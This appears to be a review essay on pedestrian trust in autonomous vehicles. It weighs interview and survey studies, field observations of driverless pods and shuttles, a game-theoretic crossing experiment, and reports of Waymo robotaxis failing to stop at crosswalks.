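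Lack of control may be part of the reason. Twelve participants talked about being unable to influence the car. One, a cyclist, said they could have made eye contact with a human driver, yelled or rung a bell, but felt "really powerless" facing an AV that didn't stop. Someone who feels this way may find an AV more frightening than a human driver even if they think a collision is less likely.

According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners feel uncomfortable about such cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers.

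### Which behaviours went with distrust?

Nordhoff and colleagues recorded which themes each person mentioned and correlated the themes. Participants who found AVs unpredictable were more likely to express distrust, to feel nervous and to describe AVs that got stuck. Those who had seen AVs stop suddenly were also more likely to feel nervous. Both results fit the account in which uncertainty lowers trust. They also somewhat support the suspicion that halts like the one in front of the family at the kerb unsettle people.

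Participants who said that AVs don't communicate clearly were more likely to distrust them and to feel unsafe. Those who distrusted AVs or felt nervous were also more likely to want a display showing that the car had detected them. Sixteen people thought explicit messages were unnecessary because the cars already drove so cautiously. These answers fit the idea that awareness signals appeal most to people who doubt that the car can see them. However, none of the participants had direct experience of such displays.

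People who described an AV stopping for someone were more likely to express distrust. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that the stops were unexpected and confusing. But distrust could also lead people to report more stops. If they wait at the kerb until the car has stopped, they see more stops than people who trust AVs, who may cross before the car needs to stop.

In their discussion, the researchers describe no link between near misses and distrust or feeling unsafe, although a link would be expected. The near-miss group had only eight people, so the researchers had little chance of finding one.

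#### What correlations between themes can show

For two themes scored 0 or 1, the correlation depends on how many people mentioned both. If n people took part, r mentioned the first theme, c mentioned the second and a mentioned both, the correlation is:

φ = (na − rc) / √(r(n − r) × c(n − c))

Of the 52 people, 19 expressed distrust and 21 mentioned an AV stopping for someone. If the two themes were unrelated, about eight people would mention both by chance (19 × 21 / 52 = 7.7). The correlation becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level when 12 people do, so whether the link is significant can depend on what four people happened to bring up. Eight people mentioned near misses. About three of them would be expected to express distrust by chance, and six would have to for that link to be significant.

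The number of comparisons is also a problem. The paper lists about 80 themes, which make more than 3,000 pairs. If the researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, up to about 150 would look significant even if no two themes were related. They describe no correction for multiple comparisons in their methods section.

Differences in how much people talk also create links between themes. Someone who speaks for an hour will mention more themes than someone who gives short answers, so any two themes will tend to occur together. How often people encounter AVs has a similar effect. Participants who were familiar with AVs were more likely to have seen them stop suddenly but also tended to consider them more reliable, probably because they had seen more of everything AVs do.

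A 0 is also ambiguous, because someone who felt distrust may not have mentioned it. Since the interviews took place at one time, they can't show whether a sudden stop made someone nervous or whether nervous people remember sudden stops better. The links are more believable where other evidence supports them, as it does for unpredictable driving. The link between stopping and distrust has no such support and may be due to chance in this sample.

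### Passengers and everyone else

Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in the wild*, surveyed 811 San Francisco Bay Area residents who had encountered AVs in real life. Unlike the interviews, this larger survey allows a comparison between the 376 people who had ridden in a robotaxi and the 435 who had encountered the cars only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers.

| | Passengers | People who had not ridden |
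|---|---|---|
| Trust AVs to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |
| Worry about malfunctions | 45% | 63% (pedestrians and cyclists) |
| Worry about unpredictable human behaviour | about 55% | about 55% |

The 43–45% figure is the relevant one for judging how pedestrians feel. The reported 61% trust in AVs across the whole sample depends on how many passengers the sample included. If only one respondent in five had been a passenger, the same answers would have given about 52%.

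Guirado and colleagues suggest that riding in a driverless car shows people first-hand how well it performs, which reduces their fear of malfunctions. In support of this, passengers worried less about malfunctions than pedestrians and cyclists did, but just as much about unpredictable human behaviour. If passengers were simply less anxious people, they should have worried less about both.

But self-selection could produce the same pattern. People who like new technology are more willing to ride in a robotaxi and less likely to expect it to malfunction, but they have no reason to think better of human drivers.

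The table's percentages imply that about 62% of the people who trusted AVs had ridden in one, compared with about 22% of those who didn't trust them. Self-selection could produce a gap of this size even if riding changed nobody's mind, because people who think robotaxis are dangerous have little reason to pay to ride in one. Riding probably does change some minds, but the survey can't show how many. Researchers could find out by offering free rides to a randomly chosen half of a group of residents and later asking everyone in the group how safe they feel crossing in front of the cars.

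National surveys show a similar gap. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car felt at least very comfortable with the idea of riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an AV, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have done so. Younger people and men also felt more comfortable around AVs in general, so age and gender explain some of the gap between riders and others.

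Passengers and pedestrians may also have different dangers in mind when they say that an AV is safe. A passenger can mean that the car will get her home unharmed, while a pedestrian, who has no seat belt or bodywork to protect her, needs the car to detect her. In the interviews, 21 people mentioned how vulnerable they or others were without such protection.

#### Is the national figure comparable?

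Guirado and colleagues compare their results with a national figure, that 13% of Americans trust AVs. By that comparison, residents who had never ridden in an AV were more than three times as likely to trust one as Americans in general.

The 13% matches a survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, and probably comes from it. But *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that AAA's figure is the share of US drivers who would trust *riding* in a self-driving vehicle. A pedestrian may trust an AV to stop for her but not want to ride in one. AAA also counted unsure people separately. According to *AAA poll shows persistent US distrust of autonomous vehicles* (Burnett, 2025), 26% of the 1,095 respondents were unsure and 61% were distrustful. Some of the unsure might have said yes if the only choices were yes and no.

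Other national surveys give quite different figures, depending on the question:

| Survey of people across the US | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, published February 2025 | Would trust riding in one | 13% |
| Pew, February 2026 (Bishop) | Extremely or very comfortable riding in one | 7% |
| Pew, February 2026 (Bishop) | At least somewhat comfortable riding in one | 23% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | At least somewhat comfortable riding alone in one | 24.7% |
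| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | At least somewhat comfortable walking or cycling near one | 22.0% |

The last row is the best match for pedestrians. The 43–45% among Bay Area residents who had never ridden in an AV is about twice the 22% figure. That is still a large difference, but being comfortable near a car isn't quite the same as trusting it to be safe.

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, roughly one American in five said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so as people who hadn't.

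Even a comparison using identical questions would not show that living among driverless cars makes people trust them. Guirado and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to live in the Bay Area may have been more trusting to begin with. Many work in technology, and companies may have launched their services there partly because residents were receptive.

### Does living among the cars change people's minds?

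Repeated polls in one city reduce the problem of residential selection, because they compare residents with earlier residents of the same place. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, reports a poll of 802 San Francisco voters. Support for allowing driverless cars to carry passengers in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%.

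People may support robotaxis because they are convenient, so support alone doesn't show that they feel safe near the cars. When pollsters asked supporters to give their reasons in their own words, 30% said that the cars drove more safely than humans. That is about a fifth of everyone polled.

GrowSF attributes the change in opinion to familiarity and the cars' safety record. Its *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) also says that high-profile incidents, notably with the company Cruise, had fed the earlier scepticism. Cruise stopped operating driverless cars in San Francisco in October 2023, soon after the first poll. Some people may therefore have changed their minds because Cruise's cars were gone, not because of their own experience with the cars that remained.

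National trends don't explain the rise well. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on annual surveys of about 2,000 drivers. Between 2019 and 2025, fewer and fewer trusted Level 4 and Level 5 technology to make crashes less likely. The figure in AAA's separate poll rose from 9% to 13% between 2024 and 2025, much less than the change in San Francisco. Something local seems to have raised support there, plausibly years of watching the cars.

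Opinion in the city is also less settled than the earlier poll's 67% suggests. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The earlier poll asked only whether people supported or opposed the service, so those with mixed feelings had to choose a side or say they didn't know.

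People can distrust driverless cars even where robotaxis operate. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates. Most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used one. The county is so large that many respondents may rarely see a robotaxi, so the survey doesn't show whether regular encounters reassure people.

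### What people see and what they hear

Residents can form opinions of driverless cars by watching them, riding in them, or reading and hearing about them. These sources give them different information, and they may not know how much each has influenced them.

#### Watching and riding

People who watch AVs mostly draw conclusions about how they behave. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees was certain that an approaching AV would slow down "because it always slows down the same way". Another took the braking as a sign that the car had detected them. Twenty participants described AVs as consistent and reliable, and they were more likely to express trust.

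*Designing Interactions With Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) describes interviews about a scenario in which shared automated vehicles drove slowly among pedestrians. Most participants thought an accident unlikely. Nine said they had gained trust by seeing the vehicle respond to other people, for instance by slowing down or showing an awareness light, and three mentioned its low speed. This is one of the few studies to report how likely people thought an accident was, but its vehicles were slow, and people may judge a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h quite differently.

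Riding in driverless cars may make them seem less dangerous to people when they are pedestrians. One interviewee no longer worried about crossing in front of AVs because, after many rides, they knew the cars would stop. However, riding doesn't show a passenger how well the car detects someone in dark clothing stepping out from between parked vans.

In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about autonomous taxis already in operation, more than 76% of respondents agreed that seeing more people use the taxis raised their trust, and about 66% considered the technology reliable and stable. A full robotaxi is evidence that its passengers trust it, but they may know no more about its failures than pedestrians do.

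#### News and other people's stories

Twenty-eight of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees mentioned reports or stories of fatal accidents, more than the 21 who described an AV stopping for someone. The researchers had prepared no questions about the news, so people apparently brought it up themselves or in answer to a follow-up. Those who mentioned such reports were more likely to consider automated driving unsafe or risky.

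The stories were mainly about Tesla's partially automated system, so they are poor evidence about robotaxis, which use different technology and don't depend on a driver to take over. In Lee and See's terms, a pedestrian who trusts a robotaxi less because of a Tesla crash has trust with low specificity. Some people distinguished between the two. One participant had heard about a Tesla that stopped suddenly and caused a pile-up, and said the story made them nervous about being near a Tesla.

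The clearest sign that news can change opinion comes from AAA surveys of US drivers, taken when very few people had met an AV. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who would be too afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. Fear rose again after several widely reported incidents, including a fatal Uber crash in March 2018. Nearly all of these drivers must have learned about the incidents from the news or from someone who had followed it.

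The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news coverage also explains why drivers' trust in high levels of automation hasn't grown since 2019. It cites reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns. This is plausible, but the surveys didn't cover what news people had seen. The foundation also found that 80.6% of drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in Level 5 vehicles. That is higher than the 63% among Bay Area pedestrians and cyclists, as one would expect if watching AVs counteracts alarming news. But the two surveys covered different groups of people and different levels of automation, so the gap may have other causes.

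Nordhoff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pyrialakou and colleagues in which people who regularly followed news about AVs felt safer sharing the road with them. In the interview study in China, which they also cite, information from traditional and social media reduced trust. The results may differ because people who follow AV news already like the technology, while others hear mainly about crashes.

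A company's reputation can affect how much pedestrians trust its driverless cars, even after they have encountered them. *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles*, from the late 2010s, reports interviews with 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's driverless cars. Those who thought well of Uber's brand, or of technology in general, tended to trust the cars more.

Most surveys ask people what they think but not why, so it is hard to say how much each source contributes. A survey could ask residents to rate Waymo's and Tesla's cars separately, and to describe the last thing they saw a driverless car do and the last thing they heard about one. If someone rated both companies' cars as equally dangerous but had seen only Waymo's, her opinion of Tesla's would have to come from something other than seeing them.

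Neither firsthand experience nor the news shows people how often AVs fail. A resident sees mostly uneventful crossings, and too few of them to reveal a rare fault, while the news covers only the faults. One reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* argued that stories about individual incidents need figures on how often they happen per ride or mile, compared with human drivers. Without such figures, a pedestrian who has crossed safely in front of a hundred robotaxis and read about one crash can't work out how dangerous the next robotaxi is.

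## Do pedestrians take more risks in front of cars they trust?

If pedestrians learn from experience that robotaxis always stop for them, they may start stepping out in front of the cars instead of waiting for a gap. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted this in 2016, when few cities had driverless cars.

### Why a car that always yields could be exploited

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them more than the driver, who may be drunk or distracted. An AV is never drunk or distracted, and its makers program it to avoid risk and obey the law. Pedestrians can therefore cross "with impunity", provided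 the car has room to brake. Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross wherever they like and AVs barely move. Planners could respond by fencing off the road and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more streets over to people on foot.

The argument depends on how likely a pedestrian thinks it is that the car won't stop. Call this probability p, the cost of a collision to her C, and the waiting time she would save T. If she measures both costs in seconds, it pays to step out when

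p × C < T

Suppose a pedestrian would give up a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid being hit, and crossing now would save her 10 seconds. If she thinks one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 1,000 seconds, so she waits. She crosses in front of a driverless car if she thinks only one in a million would fail to stop, because the expected loss is then one second.

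A pedestrian could hardly learn a probability as low as one in a million from her own crossings, so she would have to rely on what she had heard about how companies program their cars. She would also have to recognise the car as an AV. According to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball acknowledges in his paper that while AVs are still rare, people may not know which cars are automated and may wait to make sure that a car has seen them.

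Exploiting an AV is not always dangerous. A pedestrian who steps out 40 m in front of a car that reliably stops delays its passengers but runs little risk. If she steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time, however cautious its software is. The prediction that pedestrians will exploit AVs is therefore mainly about who gives way. It implies danger only if people also step out when the car has too little room to brake or has not detected them.

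### Putting trust into a model of crossing

To test whether trust makes people bolder, researchers have to separate its effect from those of speed and distance. One way is to use a choice model, which gives each option a score. A simple score for crossing is

V = b₀ + b₁ × gap + b₂ × speed + b₃ × trust + b₄ × perceived risk

and the probability that a person crosses is 1/(1 + e^−V). Researchers estimate the weights b₀ to b₄ from people's decisions. They can measure the gap and speed directly, but not trust or perceived risk. They treat these as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that they infer from several questionnaire answers. Each answer equals the latent variable multiplied by a weight, plus an error. Because the errors differ from one statement to the next, several answers together give a better estimate of trust than a single one.

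A further equation can include trust as a predictor of perceived risk. Trust can then affect crossing directly, through b₃, or indirectly, by making the crossing seem less dangerous.

In a 2024 survey of 589 people in China, Feng and colleagues found that people with greater trust were more willing to cross, and people who perceived greater risk were more cautious. *Wait or cross?* cites the survey but reports only the direction of these effects. Its own experiment with automated trucks provides estimates of their size.

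In that experiment, 603 people watched a video showing the view from the kerb of a single-lane road without a marked crossing. Nine automated trucks drove past at a steady 20 km/h, and the time gaps between them grew from 2 to 9 seconds. Participants pressed a button to show when they would cross. On average, they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about 10% accepted 3 seconds or less.

The researchers used a structural equation model, which handles latent variables in the same way but here predicts the length of the accepted gap instead of a yes-or-no choice. The model has no term for speed because all the trucks travelled at the same speed. The estimates are standardised, so 0.49 means that a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk goes with an accepted gap 0.49 standard deviations longer.

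| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Trust in automated trucks → perceived risk | −0.17 |
| Perceived risk → accepted gap | +0.49 |
| Trust → accepted gap, directly | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Trust → accepted gap, through perceived risk | −0.08 |
| Tendency to make crossing errors → accepted gap, through perceived risk | −0.17 |
| Tendency to break traffic rules → accepted gap, directly | −0.16 |

The indirect effect of trust is the product of the first two estimates (−0.17 × 0.49 = −0.08). People who trusted the trucks more accepted slightly shorter gaps. Even if the standard deviation of accepted gaps were 2 seconds, one standard deviation more trust would shorten the gap by only about a sixth of a second. People's everyday habits as pedestrians mattered about twice as much as trust.

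The order of the questionnaires weakens the conclusion that trust works through perceived risk. Participants rated the risk after they had chosen a gap, so someone who had just let several trucks go by may have called the crossing dangerous to justify waiting. Each gap was also longer than the last, so accepting a longer one required more patience as well as more caution.

The trucks never slowed down, so participants could not make one yield. The experiment found a small link between trust and the gap people accept, but it did not test whether they would step out in front of a vehicle they expected to stop.

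### People around driverless pods in London

Researchers have sought evidence about vehicles that do stop by watching people around slow driverless shuttles. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, tested Millard-Ball's prediction by examining whether people feel less vulnerable around AVs and whether they take more risks near them. The second possibility resembles risk compensation, the theory that people respond to a safety measure by being less careful. Researchers still dispute how far that theory is true.

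Before a trial of driverless pods in Greenwich in 2018, 267 people who lived or worked there rated the risk of becoming a road casualty on a scale of 1 to 7. They thought pedestrians would face about the same risk among AVs as among human-driven vehicles, but expected passengers to be at greater risk in AVs.

During the trial, observers discreetly watched 330 people, of whom 66 crossed the pods' path and 264 passed a pod or were passed by one. The four pods had the word "driverless" on their sides and travelled at about 15 km/h through a space they shared with pedestrians and cyclists. A steward sat inside each pod, but people outside couldn't see the steward's face. The table shows what the 66 people did when a pod was approaching:

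| | Share of people | Pod within 10 m when they set off | Not paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 48% | 53% | 22% |
| Crossed behind it | 41% | 96% | 15% |
| Waited for it to pass | 11% | – | 0% |

Hulse counted a distance of 10 m or less as unsafe because a pod at constant speed would cover 10.8 m in the 2.6 seconds that an average adult needs to cross its lane. By this measure, about 17 of the 66 people crossed in front of a pod that was too close. Those who crossed behind a pod often set off while it was approaching and then walked round the back.

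In two earlier studies of human-driven traffic that Hulse cites, 60% to 65% of pedestrians did not wait, compared with 89% here. The difference could reflect the boldness Millard-Ball predicted, but the setting could also explain it. The earlier studies were of ordinary roads, while these people were crossing a quiet path used by a few pods at cycling speed. They might have been equally bold in front of a slow van with a driver.

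Before the trial, most people walked in the middle of the path or spread out across it. When a pod came along, 95% of those it met head-on moved aside, as did 73% of those it approached from behind. Only one person clearly exploited a pod, a young man who deliberately stayed in front and made it follow him slowly. He eventually made an aggressive comment and gesture and let it past. Another man forced a pod to stop by pressing his face against its window, but he seems to have been curious and delighted.

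Hulse concludes that the results don't support the prediction. The survey and the passing encounters back up her conclusion, but the crossings are inconclusive. Moving aside on a wide path barely inconveniences a pedestrian, but waiting at a crossing delays her by a few seconds, so she might make room for a pod on the path and still walk out in front of it at a junction. The survey also took place before people had encountered the pods, so it can't show whether watching them stop made anyone feel safer.

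### Testing the CityMobil2 shuttles

Deliberate testing was also rare in CityMobil2, a European project. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 23 hours of video from shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, in 2015 and 2016. The shuttles had no steering wheel and averaged between 7 and 14 km/h.

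The researchers sorted 516 encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers into five types. In 186 (36%), someone crossed ahead of the shuttle, and in 37 (7%), someone stopped to let it go first. Only five involved people testing the shuttle. A teenage girl stuck out her leg, two men separately jumped into its path, two boys ran back and forth in front of it, and another man seemed to communicate with the operator on board.

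Five cases in 516 encounters is about 1%, or one every four to five hours of driving. Madigan and colleagues consider such incidents rare but note that they could still happen fairly regularly while the vehicles are new. The count includes only obvious provocation. A person who calmly crosses a little sooner than she would in front of a human driver is also taking advantage of the shuttle, but the researchers would have recorded her as crossing ahead. They had no footage of ordinary vehicles on the same routes, so they couldn't tell whether people did this more often with shuttles.

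The researchers also identified 14 near misses, most of which had little to do with people exploiting the shuttle. Several people had their backs to it or were slow to move out of its way. Five were at pedestrian crossings in Trikala, where people probably thought they had the right of way. At one of these crossings, the shuttle did not seem to stop completely. These pedestrians may have trusted the shuttle too much, but they were relying on an ordinary traffic rule rather than a belief that driverless vehicles can easily be made to yield.

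### A game of chicken with a real vehicle

If people do learn to exploit AVs, one possible remedy is a car that doesn't always give way. Soni and Fox (2026) tested such a car in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They wanted to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that stops for every obstacle makes no progress because people keep walking in front of it. Their vehicle uses a model called Sequential Chicken to decide when to slow down.

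#### How the game works

The model divides the paths of the pedestrian and the vehicle into boxes leading up to the point where they cross. The game then runs as follows:

1. On each turn, both players choose at the same moment to go slow (one box) or fast (two boxes).
2. If one goes slow and the other fast, the slow player has given way. The other then passes first, and both go fast for the rest of the encounter.
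3. If both make the same choice, they are still level, but closer to the crossing point, and they choose again.
4. If both reach the last boxes together, they "crash", and each pays a penalty measured in seconds.

Neither player can swerve, signal or stop completely. The software finds the best strategy by working backwards from the crossing point and calculating what each position is worth to a player who plays well from then on.

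No fixed choice works for two players who are level. The pedestrian would always go fast if the vehicle always gave way, and would always have to go slow if it never did. In the solution, each player gives way with some probability q that leaves the other with no better option.

Let d be the delay from giving way, A the loss each player can expect if both go fast, and B the further loss if both go slow. Going fast costs nothing if the other player gives way, so its expected cost is (1 − q)A. Going slow always costs d, and it costs B as well if the other player also goes slow, so its expected cost is d + qB. Setting the two equal gives

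q = (A − d)/(A + B)

On the last turn when giving way can still prevent a crash, the players crash if they both go fast or both go slow, because they still arrive at the same time. A and B therefore both equal the crash penalty. If giving way loses half a second and the crash penalty is 3 seconds, each player gives way with a probability q of 2.5/6, or 42%. With a very large penalty, q approaches 50%. When the players are farther away, one of them will probably give way before a crash, so A and B are smaller. If both are 0.6 seconds, q is only 8%.

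When the crash penalty is larger, players should start giving way farther from the crossing point. Researchers can therefore use where people give way to work out how bad a crash seems to them, assuming that people play as the model predicts.

#### What the 27 pedestrians did

Soni and Fox used a small, one-passenger self-driving vehicle and limited it to 0.2 m/s (less than 1 km/h) for safety. To slow the pedestrians by a similar ratio, they told the pedestrians to put one foot on every floor tile. A camera tracked each pedestrian, and whenever the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, the vehicle played the game, choosing full or half speed every half second.

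Each of the 27 participants crossed 20 times. They were told that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first, "like a human driver". An experimenter sat in the vehicle, holding down a handle that cut the power when released. If the experimenter had to release it, the participant would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

The tracking data contained 572 moments at which a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian then went first in 57% of these cases and the vehicle in 43%. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian went first and farther away after the vehicle did, so the near-even split doesn't show that they were equally assertive.

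Where people gave way is more informative. Hardly anyone had given way 4 m from the crossing point, but nearly everyone had by the time they reached it, unless the vehicle gave way first. The model reproduced this rise well but did worse in the last metre, where it predicted that people would give way about half the time and nearly all did.

#### Why a crash "cost" only three seconds

A crash penalty of 3 seconds gave the best fit. Taken literally, this means participants would rather have crashed than waited 4 seconds. Soni and Fox expect people to value a real collision at something like millions of seconds, and they suggest several reasons for the low figure.

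The emergency stop may be the most important factor. Participants knew that the experimenter would stop the vehicle before it hit them, so what the model treats as a crash was usually just a stop. Suppose a participant thought a real collision would be as bad as losing a million seconds, and that a stop would lose her no time. If she expected the emergency stop to fail three times in a million, she would behave as though a crash were only as bad as losing 3 seconds. The instructions didn't say whether participants would have to repeat a failed crossing, so they may well have thought they would lose very little time if the vehicle was stopped.

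The experimenter had to stop the vehicle three times. Each time, the participant admitted to deliberately testing the person holding the handle and said they would have been less aggressive without it. This is direct evidence that trusting a safety system can make some people bolder, although these participants were trusting a person who could stop the vehicle.

The vehicle was also too slow to do much harm. The penalty applied whenever both players were in the last boxes, even if they didn't touch, so it partly measures the mild discomfort of being close to the vehicle.

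The vehicle's strategy may have lowered the figure further. Soni and Fox programmed it with a crash penalty of 100 seconds, a value based on earlier experiments. A player with a penalty that high gives way earlier than one with a penalty of 3 seconds. Over 20 crossings, participants could have noticed this and learned to hold out. If so, they were exploiting the vehicle's caution, but this would have looked like indifference to crashing under the model, which assumes that both players have the same penalty.

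The experiment shows that people will negotiate with a vehicle that sometimes doesn't give way, but nobody faced one that always does, so it doesn't show that people would exploit such a vehicle. The game is also a risky remedy, because a threat not to slow down works only if the car sometimes keeps going, and at 50 km/h that could kill someone. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to people might be enough of a threat. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot at walking pace, but a fast car that passes close to a pedestrian leaves little margin for error.

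### Do people give way more to AVs than to human drivers?

In the modelling study *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that pedestrians gave way in 46% of avoidance events with AVs and 37% of those with human-driven vehicles, and the vehicle gave way in the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pedestrians exploited AVs.

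Both percentages come from simulated pedestrians. In real recordings from six American cities, the researchers found 411 dangerous encounters between a pedestrian and an AV and 2,404 between a pedestrian and a human-driven vehicle. They used these encounters to train two simulated pedestrians, one for each kind of vehicle, and placed them in front of recorded vehicle movements. This generated 29,934 dangerous sequences for each kind of vehicle, from which they calculated the percentages. The generated sequences add no new evidence about people, since the AV version learned pedestrian behavior only from the 411 real encounters.

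The vehicles in these sequences followed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the simulated pedestrian. A vehicle that "gave way" had slowed for another reason, such as a real pedestrian, a junction or a queue. The percentages therefore depend partly on how the recorded vehicles were moving.

The difference between AVs and human-driven vehicles also reverses at some speeds. The table shows how often pedestrians gave way in the two speed groups for which Pu and colleagues discuss both kinds of vehicle. They define fast as above 3.5 m/s for vehicles and above 1.9 m/s for pedestrians.

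| | AV | Human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle, slow pedestrian | 73.6% | 77.5% |
| Slow vehicle, fast pedestrian | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| All avoidance events | 46.1% | 37.2% |

In both groups, pedestrians gave way slightly less often to AVs, so the higher overall figure for AVs must come from the remaining speed groups or from a different mix of speeds. That makes it poor evidence that people are generally more cautious around AVs.

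In the dangerous encounters in the real recordings, pedestrians moved at an average of 1.08 m/s near AVs and 1.28 m/s near human-driven vehicles, and they responded sooner to the AVs' movements. These differences are consistent with greater caution near AVs, but they may have other causes. The "AV" was always the car that collected the data, and the paper doesn't say whether it was driving itself at the time. It carried conspicuous sensors, so people may have slowed down to look at it. It may also have braked differently from the thousands of ordinary vehicles around it, or met pedestrians in different places.

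Experiments and surveys comparing the two kinds of vehicle have also produced conflicting results. *Wait or cross?* describes an Australian survey by Zhao and colleagues (2022), in which 493 people reported more trust, less perceived risk and a more positive attitude to crossing in front of AVs than in front of human-driven vehicles. It also describes a 2019 virtual-reality experiment with 55 people in Delft, in which participants who recognised a vehicle as automated trusted it more but were less inclined to cross. According to Hulse, a statistical analysis of the same experiment found that the gap and speed reliably predicted whether people crossed, but the type of vehicle did not.

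### How caution and exploitation can both occur

The rule that stepping out is worthwhile when p × C < T can lead pedestrians either to be cautious around AVs or to exploit them. A pedestrian who has never met an AV may think p, the chance that the car won't stop, is quite high, so she waits. Once she has seen many AVs stop, or heard that they always do, her estimate of p falls and she may go sooner. Her attitude to danger is the same in both cases, so she hasn't become more reckless.

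The other two terms, C and T, vary with the situation. C is smaller for a pod at 15 km/h than for a car at 50 km/h, so people may walk out in front of the pod but wait for the car. T is larger for someone who is late for a train. On the path in Greenwich, people lost almost nothing by stepping aside, which may be why they did so even though the pods would have stopped.

A person can also be cautious and assertive in the same encounter. She may wait at the kerb until the AV slows, then cross slowly because she is sure it will remain stopped. An observer who recorded only the wait would call her cautious, but the passengers might feel she had taken advantage of them. In the treadmill experiment, more trusting participants waited longer but let the cars come closer, so it is hard to call their behaviour simply more or less risky.

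Averages can also hide differences between people. About one in five Americans expects to be bolder in front of self-driving cars, according to Batur and Pendyala's survey. Even a few bold pedestrians can hold up traffic. If one pedestrian in 100 forces AVs to stop, a car that passes 500 pedestrians on a trip will stop for about five of them.

The mix of caution and exploitation will probably change as people get used to AVs. They may tire of jumping in front of the cars to see what happens, but get into the habit of crossing sooner. The London observations lasted five weeks and the CityMobil2 recordings covered about a week in La Rochelle and a month in Trikala, so neither was long enough to show such a slow change. Researchers would have to return to the same crossings over several years and compare how people cross in front of AVs and human-driven cars approaching at the same speed and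 distance.

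## Do pedestrians' judgements match the actual danger?

Pedestrians can see how readily a driverless car yields to them, but injuries are so rare that they can hardly ever tell how likely it is to injure someone. A pedestrian may be right that driverless cars often fail to yield at her crossing but wrong to think they are more likely than human drivers to hit her. Or she may be right that they always yield but not know about a fault that could kill her.

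### What watching can reveal

A pedestrian can soon tell whether AVs usually yield to her, but she can't judge crash risk from her own crossings. According to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, human drivers in its cities have a crash that injures a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles, and its own cars have one about once every 39 million miles. Suppose she crosses in front of 10 cars a day and a car meets one crossing pedestrian per mile. She could then expect to be injured about once in 800 years if all the cars had human drivers, and once in more than 10,000 years if they were all Waymo's. These assumptions are crude, but no plausible change to them would let her notice the difference in a lifetime.

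Failures to yield often have different causes from crashes, so they aren't a good guide to crash risk. An AV may drive past a pedestrian because its software has detected her and predicts that she will wait, or because it hasn't detected her. The two cases look the same from the kerb. She is in little danger from a car that has detected her and can still brake if she moves, but a car that hasn't detected her may run her over.

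Imagine that company A's cars fail to yield in one in 10 encounters, but only one in 1,000 of those failures happens because the car didn't detect the pedestrian. Company B's cars always yield to anyone they detect, but they fail to detect one pedestrian in 1,000. In 100 crossings, a pedestrian would see about 10 failures by company A's cars and most likely none by company B's. She would prefer company B, even though its cars fail to detect people 10 times as often.

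### A reporter's crosswalk tests

Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) describes tests that Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler published in December 2024. At a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco, Fowler stepped onto the white stripes, looked at the approaching Waymo and waited. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop.

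Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. He replied that the company's predictions shouldn't take precedence over a law meant to protect him. He added that a human driver who fails to yield risks a ticket, while California had no meaningful way to ticket a driverless car. His family concluded that the safest place around an AV "is inside it, not walking around it".

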